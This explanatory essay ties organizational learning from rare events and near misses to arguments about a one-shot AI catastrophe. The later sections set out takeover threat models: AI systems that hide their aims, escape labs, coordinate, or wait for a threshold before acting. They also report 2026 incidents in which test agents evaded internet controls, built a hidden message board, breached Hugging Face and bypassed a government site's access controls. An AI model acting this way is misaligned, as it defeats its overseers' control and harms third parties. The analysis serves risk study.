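# "Learning from Samples of One or Fewer" and AI catastrophes that allow no second try

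## How do organizations learn from events that hardly ever happen?

Organizational learning is how companies, armies, hospitals and public agencies change what they do in response to experience. Much of it depends on repetition. A factory that has built four hundred aircraft builds the next one faster than it built the first. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, a 1991 paper by March, Sproull and Tamuz, is about learning from events that have happened once or never. It appeared in *Organization Science*, and the medical journal *Quality and Safety in Health Care* reprinted it in 2003. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since described an extreme version of the same problem. They argue that the worst AI disaster would be a one-shot catastrophe, after which nobody could correct the mistake and try again. To avoid it, people would have to learn beforehand from lesser events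 or imagined ones.

### Why trial and error runs out

Airlines have few crashes and armies fight few wars, yet both have to be ready for the next one. They can learn little through ordinary trial and error, which requires someone to act, see the result, try something different and see whether it works better. When the event is rare, a person may not complete that process even once in a career.

An airline with a one-in-a-hundred chance of a fatal crash each year has about an 82 percent chance (0.99 to the power of 20) of getting through twenty years without one. If the yearly chance is one in five hundred, that rises to about 96 percent (0.998 to the power of 20). Twenty years without a crash are therefore only about 1.2 times as likely at the safer airline, although the other is five times as dangerous, so managers who look only at crashes can hardly tell which of the two they run. The Flight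 Safety Foundation (2022) observed that the further commercial aviation cuts its rate of accidents and serious incidents, the less it has to learn from if it studies only those events.

Organizations also can't fix the shortage of events by waiting for more of them. Michal Tamuz, who co-wrote the 1991 paper, later surveyed how industries look for accident precursors, which are events that complete some of the steps of a known path to an accident. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, pointed out that accidents do too much damage for organizations to learn by trial and error in the usual way. The accidents that do occur are also hard to interpret. Investigators examine each one in great detail and still struggle to tell which of the conditions before it contributed and which were coincidence. Disputes over legal liability can then obscure the causes.

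Rare events are also harder to learn from when their results appear slowly, even if nobody dies. Beck and Plowman (2009), in *Experiencing Rare and Unusual Events Richly*, give the example of a company that buys a competitor. The full results may take years to appear, and by then the people who made the decision may have left.

### Getting more out of one event

March and colleagues described two ways an organization can learn when it has few events to learn from. It can experience each event more richly, or it can simulate experience it has not had.

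To experience an event richly, an organization starts by paying attention to more aspects of it while it is still going on. Members ask what the event means today, what it may mean tomorrow and how their own response is changing what they believe. They then learn from living through the event, as Beck and Plowman put it, and not merely from its result. In *Near-Histories and Strategy Emergence*, Lamberg, Vaara and colleagues (2025) draw attention to a phrase on the first page of the 1991 paper, "collateral consequences", which covers everything people run into while making a decision and carrying it out, long before the outcome is known. A company that buys its competitor learns the outcome only years later, but in the meantime it finds out how good its forecasts were, which engineers resigned and whether its accountants can merge two sets of books. These observations enlarge the sample,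 but they all come from one event. A hundred observations of one war may teach an army more about that war than about the next.

People who experience the same incident often draw different lessons from it, and March and colleagues saw this as a resource. An organization that collects many members' interpretations ends up with what they called a "mosaic of conflicting lessons". Beck and Plowman explain the benefit by citing the organizational theorist George Huber, who argued that more varied interpretations give an organization a wider range of possible actions.

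A less obvious part of the argument is that organizations also learn their preferences from events. A merger that doubles sales and drives away half the research staff is a success to some managers and a disaster to others, and by arguing over it they discover which of those results they care about. When such differences come into the open, March and colleagues wrote, "organizations learn what they are". A single event can therefore change an organization's beliefs and also the standards it uses to judge outcomes. Ordinary trial and error depends on already having those standards, since somebody has to know what an error is before correcting it.

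No organization can give every event this treatment, so its members single out critical incidents. A reader's brief notes on the paper, *Learning From Samples of One or Fewer, March, Sproull & Tamuz (1991)* (2007), list what makes an incident critical: its place in the course of history, its place in the development of belief, and its metaphorical power. An incident's place in history depends on its consequences. For example, officers study a war that redraws a border because it changes their army's task for decades. An incident has a place in the development of belief when it upsets something people took for granted, as when an aircraft of a trusted type crashes. It has metaphorical power when it can stand for a whole class of problems, so that colleagues need only mention its name. These are all reasons why an event holds attention, but they are much weaker reasons for thinking it typical,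 so an incident that makes an excellent story may be a poor guide to the next case.

### Learning from what did not happen

Simulated experience varies in how close it is to real events. A near-history is an event that almost happened, such as a collision between two aircraft that passed too close, and that people can study as if it had happened. A hypothetical history is an imagined or simulated course of events that could have happened under plausible conditions that never arose. Lamberg and colleagues use another term from the 1991 paper, "alternative histories", for asking how the past might have gone differently.

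An event that did not happen can count as evidence because what did happen was partly luck. The same crew, weather and runway could have produced a smooth landing, a bad scare or a crash. What happened is one draw from a distribution of possible events, and a learner who mistakes that draw for the whole distribution will read a smooth landing as proof that the approach was safe. The airline needs to know about the distribution because the next landing will be another draw from it. Engineers thought this way long before 1991. According to Tamuz, people in the nuclear and chemical industries have long assumed that only chance separates a near accident from an accident, and she cites a 1931 book on industrial accidents for the idea.

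If each of the two imaginary airlines has a hundred near misses for every crash, then over twenty years the dangerous airline can expect about twenty near misses and the safer one about four. Managers can use that difference to tell the airlines apart without waiting for a deadly crash.

But a lot depends on that supposition. If one airline's crews are unusually good at getting out of trouble, that airline will have more near misses per crash, and a count of near misses will make it look worse than it is. Mossel and Ohannessian (2019) proved a general limit of this sort in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*. The missing mass is the probability that the next draw from a distribution will be something not yet in the sample. They showed that no method can estimate that probability to within a set percentage of its true value for every possible distribution. The learner must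 first assume something about the distribution's structure, such as how quickly probabilities fall off as outcomes get rarer. An organization that learns from a near miss makes an assumption of that kind about how near misses and accidents are related, whether or not anyone writes it down.

Somebody also has to recognize an event as a near-history. Tamuz describes a near miss over La Guardia Airport in New York that air traffic controllers did not report, because it did not meet the formal definition of an operational error. She says an organization can "define away" a danger in this way. In other cases, when two aircraft came closer together than the rules allowed, officials could classify the event as a controller's operational error or a pilot's deviation, depending on whom they held accountable. They kept the two kinds of report in separate databases, which made it harder to search for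 causes common to both.

Hypothetical histories don't require a near miss to have happened, but they rely more on assumptions. Lamberg and colleagues mention a simulation of the early minivan market in which Engler, Cattani and Porac compared the strategies that General Motors, Chrysler and Ford pursued with strategies the companies might have pursued. They obtained several counterfactual histories from one set of data and considered how likely each was. Unlike a near miss, which includes facts that nobody chose, a simulation contains only what its builders put in and what follows from that, though the results can still surprise them.

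### When agreement and accuracy pull apart

March and colleagues judged learning by its validity and reliability. *The Politics of Learning from Rare Events* adopts their definitions. Validity is the extent to which people can use what they have learned for understanding, prediction and control, and reliability is the extent to which their understanding of the experience is public, stable and shared. A reliable interpretation may therefore be false. An organization needs some of each, because its members cannot act together without a shared account of what happened, and they will act together on a mistake if that account is wrong.

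The loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 shows how past experience can lead an organization to dismiss a warning. *Dealing with Unusual Experiences* (Garud, Dunbar and Bartel, 2010) describes how, during the flight, mission control received video that appeared to show a piece of insulating foam hitting the underside of the wing. Foam had fallen on most earlier flights without doing significant damage. NASA had treated falling foam as a risk to a shuttle in flight early in the program, but had later reclassified it as an acceptable risk. Some engineers thought the piece in the blurry image looked larger than earlier ones and wanted immediate tests. Others pointed to the record and saw no need for action. The engineers could not convince them, NASA took no further action, and the shuttle broke up on its return to Earth.

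The case closely fits the distinction between reliability and validity, though Garud and colleagues do not analyze it in those terms. The belief that foam was a routine maintenance matter was highly reliable, because years of flights had confirmed it, most people held it, and NASA's own categories expressed it. The engineers' doubt was more valid, but hardly anyone shared it. The burden of proof fell on the doubters, who would have needed strong evidence within days about an event unlike those on file.

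Noticing more aspects of an event, collecting more readings of it and studying events that did not happen all raise validity, but they also produce more views, which makes it harder to reach a settled account. Simply listening to more people would therefore not have been enough for NASA. Beck and Plowman suggest that middle managers, who hear from both the front line and the top, should first bring conflicting views to the surface and later combine them into something people can act on. They illustrate this model with the Columbia disaster, where in their view middle managers had too little part, but they did not test it on organizations that worked the recommended way. The process also takes time, which is limited while a shuttle is in orbit.

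March and colleagues claimed little for their methods. The paper's abstract warns that these are "not guaranteed to lead to consistent agreement on interpretations, valid knowledge", better performance or survival, and promises only possible insights into learning from "fragments of history". The caveat about survival matters more than its place at the end of the list suggests, because a firm can study its one crisis from every side, learn a great deal, and still fail in the next.

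### Later work on rare events

In 2009 *Organization Science* returned to the subject with a group of articles. *Experiencing the Improbable*, the introduction by Lampel, Shamsie and Shapira (2009), describes two views of a rare event. It can be a probability estimate, which people usually calculate from how often the event has occurred, or an occasion for sensemaking, which means working out what something unfamiliar means. The 1991 paper contains both views, and they are in tension. A single event is nearly worthless to a statistician who counts frequencies, but it is worth studying for someone trying to make sense of it, precisely because nothing like it is on record.

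People trying to make sense of a rare event tend to focus on its peculiarities and on outside interference, according to *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events*, and so find reasons why it holds no lesson for the organization as a whole. Uncertainty also leads them to think wishfully and rely on what they already believed, and their reactions depend heavily on what those beliefs are and how strongly they hold them. This is a problem for the advice to gather more interpretations, because colleagues with the same training may all interpret the event through the same prior belief.

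*Learning Through Rare Events* reports a more hopeful finding. It uses interviews and archives to trace what happened after the roof of the Baltimore & Ohio Railroad Museum collapsed while the staff were preparing a fair for the 175th anniversary of American railroading, and it concludes that organizations learn "through" rare events more than "from" them. Over a series of interruptions, the staff strengthened general routines for interpreting what was going on, relating to others and restructuring their work, more than they learned about roofs. Those routines remain useful even if no roof ever collapses again. Garud and colleagues expect an organization's accumulated stories to help in a similar way, because members facing a strange new experience can recall how colleagues dealt with earlier ones and get ideas from that.

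*The Politics of Learning from Rare Events* is a historical study of four actors who tried to learn from the sinking of the ferry *Estonia* in the Baltic Sea in 1994. Earlier models had assumed that organizations always want valid new knowledge, which then spreads until everyone shares it. In this case, politics shaped how the actors traded validity against reliability, meaning how widely the knowledge was shared. The knowledge they reached was sometimes both valid and widely shared, but more often it was only partly valid and partly shared. The researchers don't consider this a failure, because different actors attended to different aspects of the disaster and their conflict kept those aspects under consideration. This is a reasonable defense of disagreement after an accident, when there is time to keep arguing. It is weaker when people must settle on one course of action before the next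 event.

March and colleagues treated near-histories as something to learn from, whereas Lamberg and colleagues, in a later study of the Finnish company Nokia, treat them as causes of change. In the mid-1970s the Finnish government planned a state-owned electronics conglomerate. Nokia's managers resisted and the plan failed, but during the struggle electronics moved from the edge of the company's strategy toward its center. In the late 1980s Nokia tried to set up a joint venture in automotive electronics with the Swedish carmaker Volvo. That also failed, but it led to large research projects whose results later became key parts of Nokia's transformation. In both episodes people reacted to an event they expected, drew in allies and revised their expectations, and the new direction continued even though the event never happened. Two episodes from one company, which the researchers picked because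 they were revealing, cannot show how often this happens, but they do show that preparing for an event can change an organization whether or not the event occurs, and that the change may have little to do with what its managers were preparing for.

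## Why might an AI catastrophe allow no second try?

When an airliner crashes, investigators study the wreck and other airlines can read their report. March and colleagues took for granted that someone would be left to learn. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, considered disasters that might leave no one. He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. People learned to manage epidemics, car accidents and poisonous foods by trial and error because these happened many times and humanity survived. With existential risks, he wrote, "there is no opportunity to learn from errors", so societies would have to foresee such threats and pay to prevent them before any occurred.

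Bostrom's earliest example of an existential risk that people created is the first atomic bomb test, in 1945. Some people worried at the time that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Scientists now know that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as a risk because people have to decide on the evidence they have. The physicists could not safely test the possibility by experiment, so they relied on calculation.

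Bostrom acknowledged in a footnote that milder versions of a disaster sometimes help people estimate the risk of a severe one. Small meteor impacts, for instance, help scientists estimate how likely a huge one is. He saw no such precedent for most of the serious risks. His list included a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any person) with badly chosen goals. In his example, someone asks the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Much of the later debate is about whether the failures of weaker machines can help people estimate this risk, as small meteor impacts do for large ones.

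### Before and after

In a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that people would have to get alignment right on the "first critical try". Alignment means giving an AI system the goals and behavior that its developers intend. The first critical try is the first time an AI system could take over if it tried, so that safety depends on its motives.

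In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which describes the same difficulty as a gap between "before" and "after". Before, an AI system is too weak to kill everyone or to resist attempts to change its goals. After, it "must never try to kill us, because it would succeed".

*A Closer Look at Before And After*, part of the book's online supplement, explains the gap with a story about a co-worker named Bob. You are thinking of making Bob the dictator of your country, so you first make him mock dictator of your town to see whether he abuses his power. But Bob knows that his neighbors are watching and can still beat him up and refuse him the job. He also has no army to intimidate parliament. Even if he behaved perfectly as mock dictator, you would learn little about what he would do with a real dictator's powers.

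The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers will eventually build an AI system, or a group of systems, that could kill everyone and take over the world if it tried.
2. From then on, survival depends on what the system is motivated to do, because nobody could stop it.
3. If its motives turn out to be wrong, nobody will be left to correct them and try again.
4. Until then, developers can test motives only in systems too weak to take over, and those tests reveal too little about a system that is strong enough.
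5. So developers must get the motives right the first time, with methods they could never fully test in the conditions that matter.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that problems allowing no second try can sometimes be solved. Designers of space probes face a similar problem and sometimes succeed, because they have robust tools and strong predictive theories. Yudkowsky and Soares want everyone to stop trying to build superintelligence because they think AI researchers have neither.

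### When is a first try frightening?

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith (2024) separates three claims that people often conflate when they discuss a first critical try. The claims are that people have to avoid the failure the first time, that nobody learns from a failure that kills everyone, and that people can't learn enough from lower-stakes cases to prepare for the real one.

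People very often have to succeed the first time. Someone who never wants an upset stomach from bottled water has to be right about the first bottle and every bottle after it. People also routinely risk fatal errors they couldn't learn from. Any bottle might contain a deadly poison, but people drink anyway because poison is so unlikely. Carlsmith makes the same point about a small scientific experiment near a supervolcano. If the experiment set off an eruption that ended humanity, nobody could correct the error, but the experimenters may have excellent reasons to think this won't happen.

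AI would be different if a failure were reasonably likely and people could not study it beforehand in safer conditions. Carlsmith's counterexample is the moon landing, which was complicated but which people got right the first time. He says people generally manage this by working in lower-stakes settings that resemble the real one closely enough to teach them what they need. For example, two months before the July 1969 landing, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lunar module to within about fifteen kilometers of the Moon's surface and came back. They did not try the last part of the descent, but the Moon's gravity works the same way in a rehearsal as in a landing. An AI system might behave differently in a rehearsal than in the real situation if it can tell whether a takeover would succeed.

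*Irretrievability, or Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had already drawn a similar distinction between having to succeed on the first critical try and being unable to learn anything about alignment before it. The essay also quotes the view that AI systems may behave deceptively before they can do so competently, which would give researchers some chances to correct them. Carlsmith did not try to settle how much researchers could learn, but he thought it especially important whether AI systems would be working against the people who study their motives.

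### Four ways to hold decisive power

Another premise is that some AI system will be able to take over. Carlsmith calls this ability a decisive strategic advantage and describes four forms of it.

In the simplest case, a unilateral advantage, one AI system could take over without help from any other, so disaster requires only that this system try. Carlsmith thinks people may be able to avoid ever creating such a system, and should work at it, by spreading power widely and continually improving defensive technology so that the rest of the world can resist any single system. Avoiding it becomes much harder if one system can copy or improve itself very fast, or starts far ahead of its rivals.

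The defenses may themselves consist of powerful AI. A bank that faces a superintelligent hacker may need a superintelligent system to guard its network, and an army that faces an AI-run military may want its own. These systems could overpower humanity if they coordinated, even though none could alone. Carlsmith thinks AI systems will probably gain this ability eventually if AI development continues unabated. It isn't inevitable, because humans could do part of the defending with simpler tools whose properties they can verify, and because the systems may have no private channel for plotting. He thinks preventing such coordination could be an important defense against systems only somewhat above human level, but it looks difficult against much more capable ones.

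AI systems might also take power from humans without communicating with each other. One might escape from a laboratory and copy itself onto server farms in one country, while another does the same elsewhere without knowing about the first. A war could make seizing power attractive to many systems at once, or one system's open rebellion could prompt others to join. If enough systems acted within a short period, people could lose control permanently. Carlsmith calls this a short-term correlation advantage and thinks it is even harder to avoid than a coordination advantage, because cutting the systems off from each other does not remove it.

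A long-term correlation advantage exists when such bids for power would add up to a takeover even if spread over a long period. It is easier to avoid than the short-term kind because people have more time, perhaps six months rather than a few days, to notice each escape and regain control before the next. It is also the case most like an airline's, since people survive each escape and can investigate it.

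Carlsmith adds that people may not know a first critical try is happening, and that success does not end the danger, because somebody may then build a more powerful system.

### Many shots and many misses

Barak (2025), a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, accepts in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* that AI could cause a catastrophe but rejects the sharp line between before and after. He points out that capabilities have so far grown continuously, though exponentially. Different skills pass the human level at different times, and people who use AI also become better at defending themselves and studying its risks. He had earlier predicted in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that there would be no discrete "AGI moment" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can).

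In the discussion under his review, Barak extended the example to many generations of Bobs, who start as interns, go on to manage other Bobs, and perhaps become the actual mayor of a town and then govern a province. For the final betrayal to come as a surprise, every one of them would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other work. Barak finds this highly unlikely. He expects failures that grow in size, and he thinks people might still explain them away, in which case humanity would have "had many shots and missed them all".

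In Barak's bad case, the failures are visible and people fail to act on them, as happened at NASA with the foam that destroyed Columbia. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, by contrast, argues that people probably survive if AI can be made safe through the ordinary engineering cycle of building something, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. The worlds in which AI kills everyone are therefore generally those in which that cycle breaks down.

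Other researchers have also moved away from the idea of a single try. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that this expectation "has been waning". It quotes Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, saying that developers can adapt their safeguards step by step as models change. In the same article, the AI researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues that developers can fail many times and still recover, because building a new model costs too much for any one developer to gain a decisive advantage.

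If Barak is right about cost, a unilateral advantage becomes much less likely, but many expensive models from several companies could still hold a coordination advantage. He accepts that once AI models are deeply integrated into the world's infrastructure, they could cause extinction if they all turned malicious at once. He therefore agrees with the book that AI could become that powerful, but disagrees about how much people will have learned by then.

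### Does a gradual path help?

A commenter whom Barak addressed as one of the book's authors replied that gradual progress does not remove the gap between conditions where people observe their failures and learn from them and conditions where "failure kills the observer". However smoothly capabilities rise, lessons learned under the first conditions still have to hold under the second. Another commenter answered that some lessons do carry over. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, so different conditions alone do not show that a method will fail.

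Several reviewers think the book's argument depends on a sudden jump in capability. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) writes that Yudkowsky and Soares never clearly explain why they expect a clean break between AI that researchers can safely study and AI that marks a point of no return. He suggests they may be assuming a leap like the one from chimpanzee to human intelligence. He also doubts their analogies with space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security, because a technology without a clear precedent may not resemble any of them. In *More Was Possible*, the editor Clara Collier likewise argued that slow, continuous progress would give people more than one chance.

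Mowshowitz (2025), in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that the book does not depend on a jump. His logic is right, since a prisoner who digs a little every night makes continuous progress, yet there is still a first night on which he can escape. But a narrower form of Kraus's objection remains. If the first system able to take over is nearly the same as the last one that was not, methods that worked on the earlier system might also work on the later one. Whether they do depends on how the later system responds to its new opportunity to take over.

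In the discussion of Barak's review, a commenter gave a simple model of that response. Suppose an AI system's estimate of its chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and it will act only when the estimate reaches 23 percent. It does nothing for 22 days and makes an all-out attempt on the next, so its behavior changes suddenly even though its capability has risen steadily.

A higher threshold also makes people less likely to get a warning in the form of a failed takeover they can study. If the system's estimates are accurate, one that acts at a 23 percent chance of success will fail 77 times in a hundred, while one that waits until it is 95 percent sure will fail only five times in a hundred.

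Barak replied that there would be more than one such system. With many copies running and several companies releasing models, some would probably act too early and get caught. He also doubts that a model would care only about takeover and wait for a later generation to carry it out. If models were developing a tendency to pursue hidden goals, he expects people would see it in smaller matters first, and he notes that he and his colleagues had already observed some of it.

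Another commenter described a harder case, in which AI systems above one level of capability can reliably hide their aims, but takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level. Researchers can catch and study only the systems below the first level, yet their methods have to work up to the second. The systems they catch are also unrepresentative, since they are the ones that hide badly. Near the first level, if a new training method makes the signs of scheming disappear, researchers cannot tell whether it removed the scheming or made the system slightly better at concealing it. The commenter called the example relatively pessimistic but not totally implausible.

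This seems a stronger objection to Barak than the general point about crossing a gap, because it explains why failures might stop appearing while the danger kept growing. Similarly, when an airline receives fewer reports of near misses, its crews may be flying more safely or just reporting less. Visible misbehavior in today's models supports Barak's claim that weaker systems will give themselves away, but it cannot show whether more capable ones would.

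### How much time to learn?

Even defenders of the book accept that people will learn something beforehand. Max Harms, whose response Mowshowitz summarizes, says its authors expect researchers to learn a lot from current AI, but not nearly enough. The argument is also partly about time. Mowshowitz thinks even the "slow" progress of recent years is so fast that humanity, which is ignoring many clear warnings, effectively gets one shot.

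Barak's case relied on a graph by the research organization METR showing the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. In 2025 he described that length as roughly quadrupling every year, which means doubling every six months. At that pace he expected substantial gaps between an AI that matches a top computer security expert, one that matches a top hacking team and one that matches a leading state. If the length doubled every four months instead of every six, progress would still be continuous, but researchers would have a third less time to understand one generation's failures before the next arrived.

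Some slack has appeared that pessimists did not expect. Jeffrey Ladish, another writer whom Mowshowitz quotes, says Yudkowsky once thought AI would pass very quickly from the level of a "village idiot" to that of Einstein. Ladish thinks this view was understandable but quite wrong, and he hopes systems within that range can help with alignment research. A commenter on *The Problem* guessed that a three-year window with nearly human-level systems would reduce the chance of an AI takeover to about a third of what it would otherwise be.

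In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Barak wrote that models were becoming better aligned by several measures as they became more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. He also thought capabilities might be starting to improve faster, as developers began to use AI to speed up AI development.

### A problem that organization researchers share

Writers on AI risk take up the same problem as March and colleagues, but there is no clear sign that the 1991 paper influenced them. Carlsmith, Barak and Kraus all discuss how far smaller failures can prepare people for a larger one, and none of them mentions the paper.

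Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, draws on organization research, though the 1991 paper is not among his six references. He starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's claim that catastrophic accidents are unavoidable in sufficiently complex systems. Other researchers responded by studying nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and electrical grids that mostly avoided such accidents, and called them high-reliability organizations. Members of these organizations assume there are kinds of failure they have not seen yet. They investigate near misses, seek several interpretations of any event, practice improvising and let anyone raise an alarm. They also treat a period without failures as a sign that they may not be looking hard enough. That habit would be useful with AI systems that might be hiding their aims, because people who had it would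 not be reassured by a clean record.

Dietterich, a computer scientist, wants people and AI systems to form high-reliability organizations and opposes deploying AI where the organization around it cannot be reliable. He cites the South Wales police, who used face recognition at fifteen public events and caught 234 wanted people but also had 2,451 false alarms. Officers with time to check every alarm might handle that safely, but an officer with a body camera who is facing someone who may be armed could not.

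He also proposes that AI systems watch their human colleagues for overconfidence and complacency, and be able to halt operations when they find it. That may be sensible for a surgical robot or an autonomous weapon, two of the uses he had in mind. But the same ability would give a system whose motives are in doubt another way to resist the people trying to correct it.

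## Can near misses stand in for the catastrophe itself?

March and colleagues recognized that near misses are hard to interpret because they are evidence of both danger and safety. When a controller notices in time and two airliners miss each other by 200 feet, the event shows that aircraft can get onto a collision course, but also that controllers can catch the mistake.

Both conclusions are right, but they concern different quantities. The collision rate is the rate at which aircraft get too close, multiplied by the chance that a close approach ends in a collision. A near miss is a reason to raise the estimate of the first and lower the estimate of the second. Suppose an airline expects two close approaches a year and has ten, all of which end safely. Its managers should conclude that close approaches are much more common than they believed. But they have learned very little about how well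 crews escape, because ten escapes in a row have a probability of 90 percent if one close approach in a hundred ends in a collision, and 99 percent if one in a thousand does. They should therefore be more worried about collisions at the end of the year than they were at the start.

### Why people feel safer afterwards

People often take near misses as reassurance rather than as warnings. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. The participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, although only luck had prevented a failure. In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave all the participants data about failures and gave some of them an additional paragraph about near misses. Those who read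 that paragraph felt safer than the others and tended to choose the riskier option.

How people interpret a near miss can reverse this effect. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people underestimate the next danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but take more precautions when they see it as one that almost happened. The security expert Bruce Schneier quotes their research in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*.

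Airlines have strong reasons to learn from near misses, and they partly do. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) studied whether airlines could keep improving now that accidents are rare. The data covered 64 airlines from 1990 to 2007, according to The Enterprise. Airlines improved after their own accidents and those of other airlines, but they learned from near misses only when the signs of risk were obvious. Madsen told The Daily Universe (2016) that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry does. Even so, they paid more attention to risks that had already led to accidents than to risks that might do so in future. This is a serious limitation for preventing the first disaster of its kind, because no earlier accident has shown that its precursors are dangerous.

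Airlines also learn more when their mishaps have varied causes. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, used data on accidents and incidents at US commercial airlines from 1983 to 1997 and measured learning by how much each airline's rates of these later fell. Airlines whose mishaps had more varied causes went on to have fewer accidents. One executive described two accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing the plane. In the other, a maintenance crew forgot to replace covers on the engines, which then lost their oil in flight. The accidents seemed unrelated until the airline investigated further and found that its emphasis on leaving on time had contributed to both. If the two accidents had been similar, the airline might simply have blamed the pilots.

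The benefit applied mainly to specialist airlines. Generalists learned more from other airlines' experience and from general improvements in technology. The study is also limited as evidence about catastrophes. The nine largest US airlines averaged 3.1 accidents and 18 serious incidents a year between 1986 and 1996, and most accidents were not serious, so they had plenty of chances to learn. Haunschild and Sullivan also counted accidents and incidents together as errors, so their result does not show how much an airline could have learned from near misses alone.

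### Turning near misses into a probability

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses near misses to estimate how often accidents will happen. For each event at a reactor, its analysts estimate the probability that the core would be damaged, given what had already gone wrong. They count the event as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million. They then add up these probabilities and divide by the number of reactor-years, where one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year.

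In an invented example, fifty reactors run for ten years, or 500 reactor-years, with six precursors but no core damage. In the worst precursor, a storm cuts off outside power and one of two backup generators fails to start. The chance that the other generator also fails is 0.04, and the chance that the crew then cannot restore power in time is 0.1, so the conditional probability of core damage is 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.004. The other five precursors are pump failures with a conditional probability of 0.0002 each, or 0.001 together. The total is 0.005, and dividing by 500 gives 0.00001, or one core-damage accident every 100,000 reactor-years. If analysts knew only that 500 reactor-years had passed without core damage, they could rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only rates above about one accident every 170 reactor-years.

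The extra precision comes from the 0.04 and the 0.1, which are assumptions about steps that never happened. Suppose contaminated fuel stopped the first generator and the second draws on the same tank, so the chance that the second also fails might be 0.5. That event's conditional probability then rises to 0.05, and the estimated accident rate becomes about ten times as high, although the analysts have seen the same six events.

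Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) object more broadly in *Unsafe at any AUC* that accidents come from combinations of causes, not from a simple chain of precursors, and can happen when every component works as specified. Organizations that multiply small failure probabilities without checking each one get a false sense of control. Reactor analysts can partly answer this objection, because plants regularly test their generators and pumps and can compare the assumed failure rates with the results.

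Nobody has a trusted model of this kind for an AI takeover. The closest thing may be METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which lists 44 cases in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) clearly acted against the user's intentions. METR grades each case by how far the agent overstepped its task and how much it deceived people. It then compares the most severe cases with what an agent would need to do to start a minimal "rogue deployment" (roughly, agents running outside their developer's control). Making such a deployment survive a determined effort to shut it down appeared well beyond the abilities METR had observed. But METR does not estimate the probability of that step or of anything that would have to follow it.

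Such estimates would be much harder to make than those for a generator. An AI system trying to take over might coordinate its steps, whereas a generator does not time its failure to coincide with another's, so forecasters could not safely multiply the probabilities of the AI's steps as if they were independent. Developers also replace their models every few months, which makes old failure rates a poor guide. Forecasters who agree about every incident on METR's list could still differ a thousandfold about the chance of a takeover.

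### The Uber crash

Near misses can still reveal which safeguards are weak, if someone examines them. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, reports that Uber's cars had driven the same test circuit about 50,000 times. Police investigators calculated that Herzberg would have been safe if she had walked 2.1 feet further, which takes about half a second.

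Uber's self-driving car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before hitting her. Its software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", and after each change it stopped using her earlier path to predict where she would go. It identified an emergency with 1.2 seconds left, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay to check for false alarms and avoid too much hard braking. The operator, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, was looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show.

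Operators regularly met people crossing the road outside crosswalks, yet Uber had not designed the software to assign a goal to such pedestrians. The 50,000 laps were mostly evidence about cars with an attentive person on board. Some of that evidence came from cars with two operators, which was a safer arrangement than the single operator Uber switched to five months before the crash.

If Herzberg had been half a second further along, the same faults would have produced a near miss, and Uber probably would not have learned much from it. The company had no safety management system, staff could not halt testing over a safety concern, and managers reportedly did not always act quickly on incidents. After her death, federal investigators examined both the car and the company, and Macrae was able to analyze 48 reports. People could have learned some of the same lessons from Uber's near misses,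 but they looked that thoroughly only because she died.

### OpenAI's 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models when its agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. The agents shared discoveries on an improvised message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot", a harmful but survivable incident that shows a larger danger.

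OpenAI had an earlier warning in late May, when one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who responded to a related server outage in early July did not know about the board or understand its significance. The security team unintentionally cleared the board when it rebuilt the server, tests resumed, and by July 8 the agents had made another. OpenAI had a system for monitoring agents' written reasoning, but it was not running on these tests. The company later found that the system's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

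Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving by October 16. Most were from May or June, and the company found or disclosed them months later. In one case, an agent got past access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The agent repeatedly questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. The AI model grading its work did not consistently mark the behavior as a problem.

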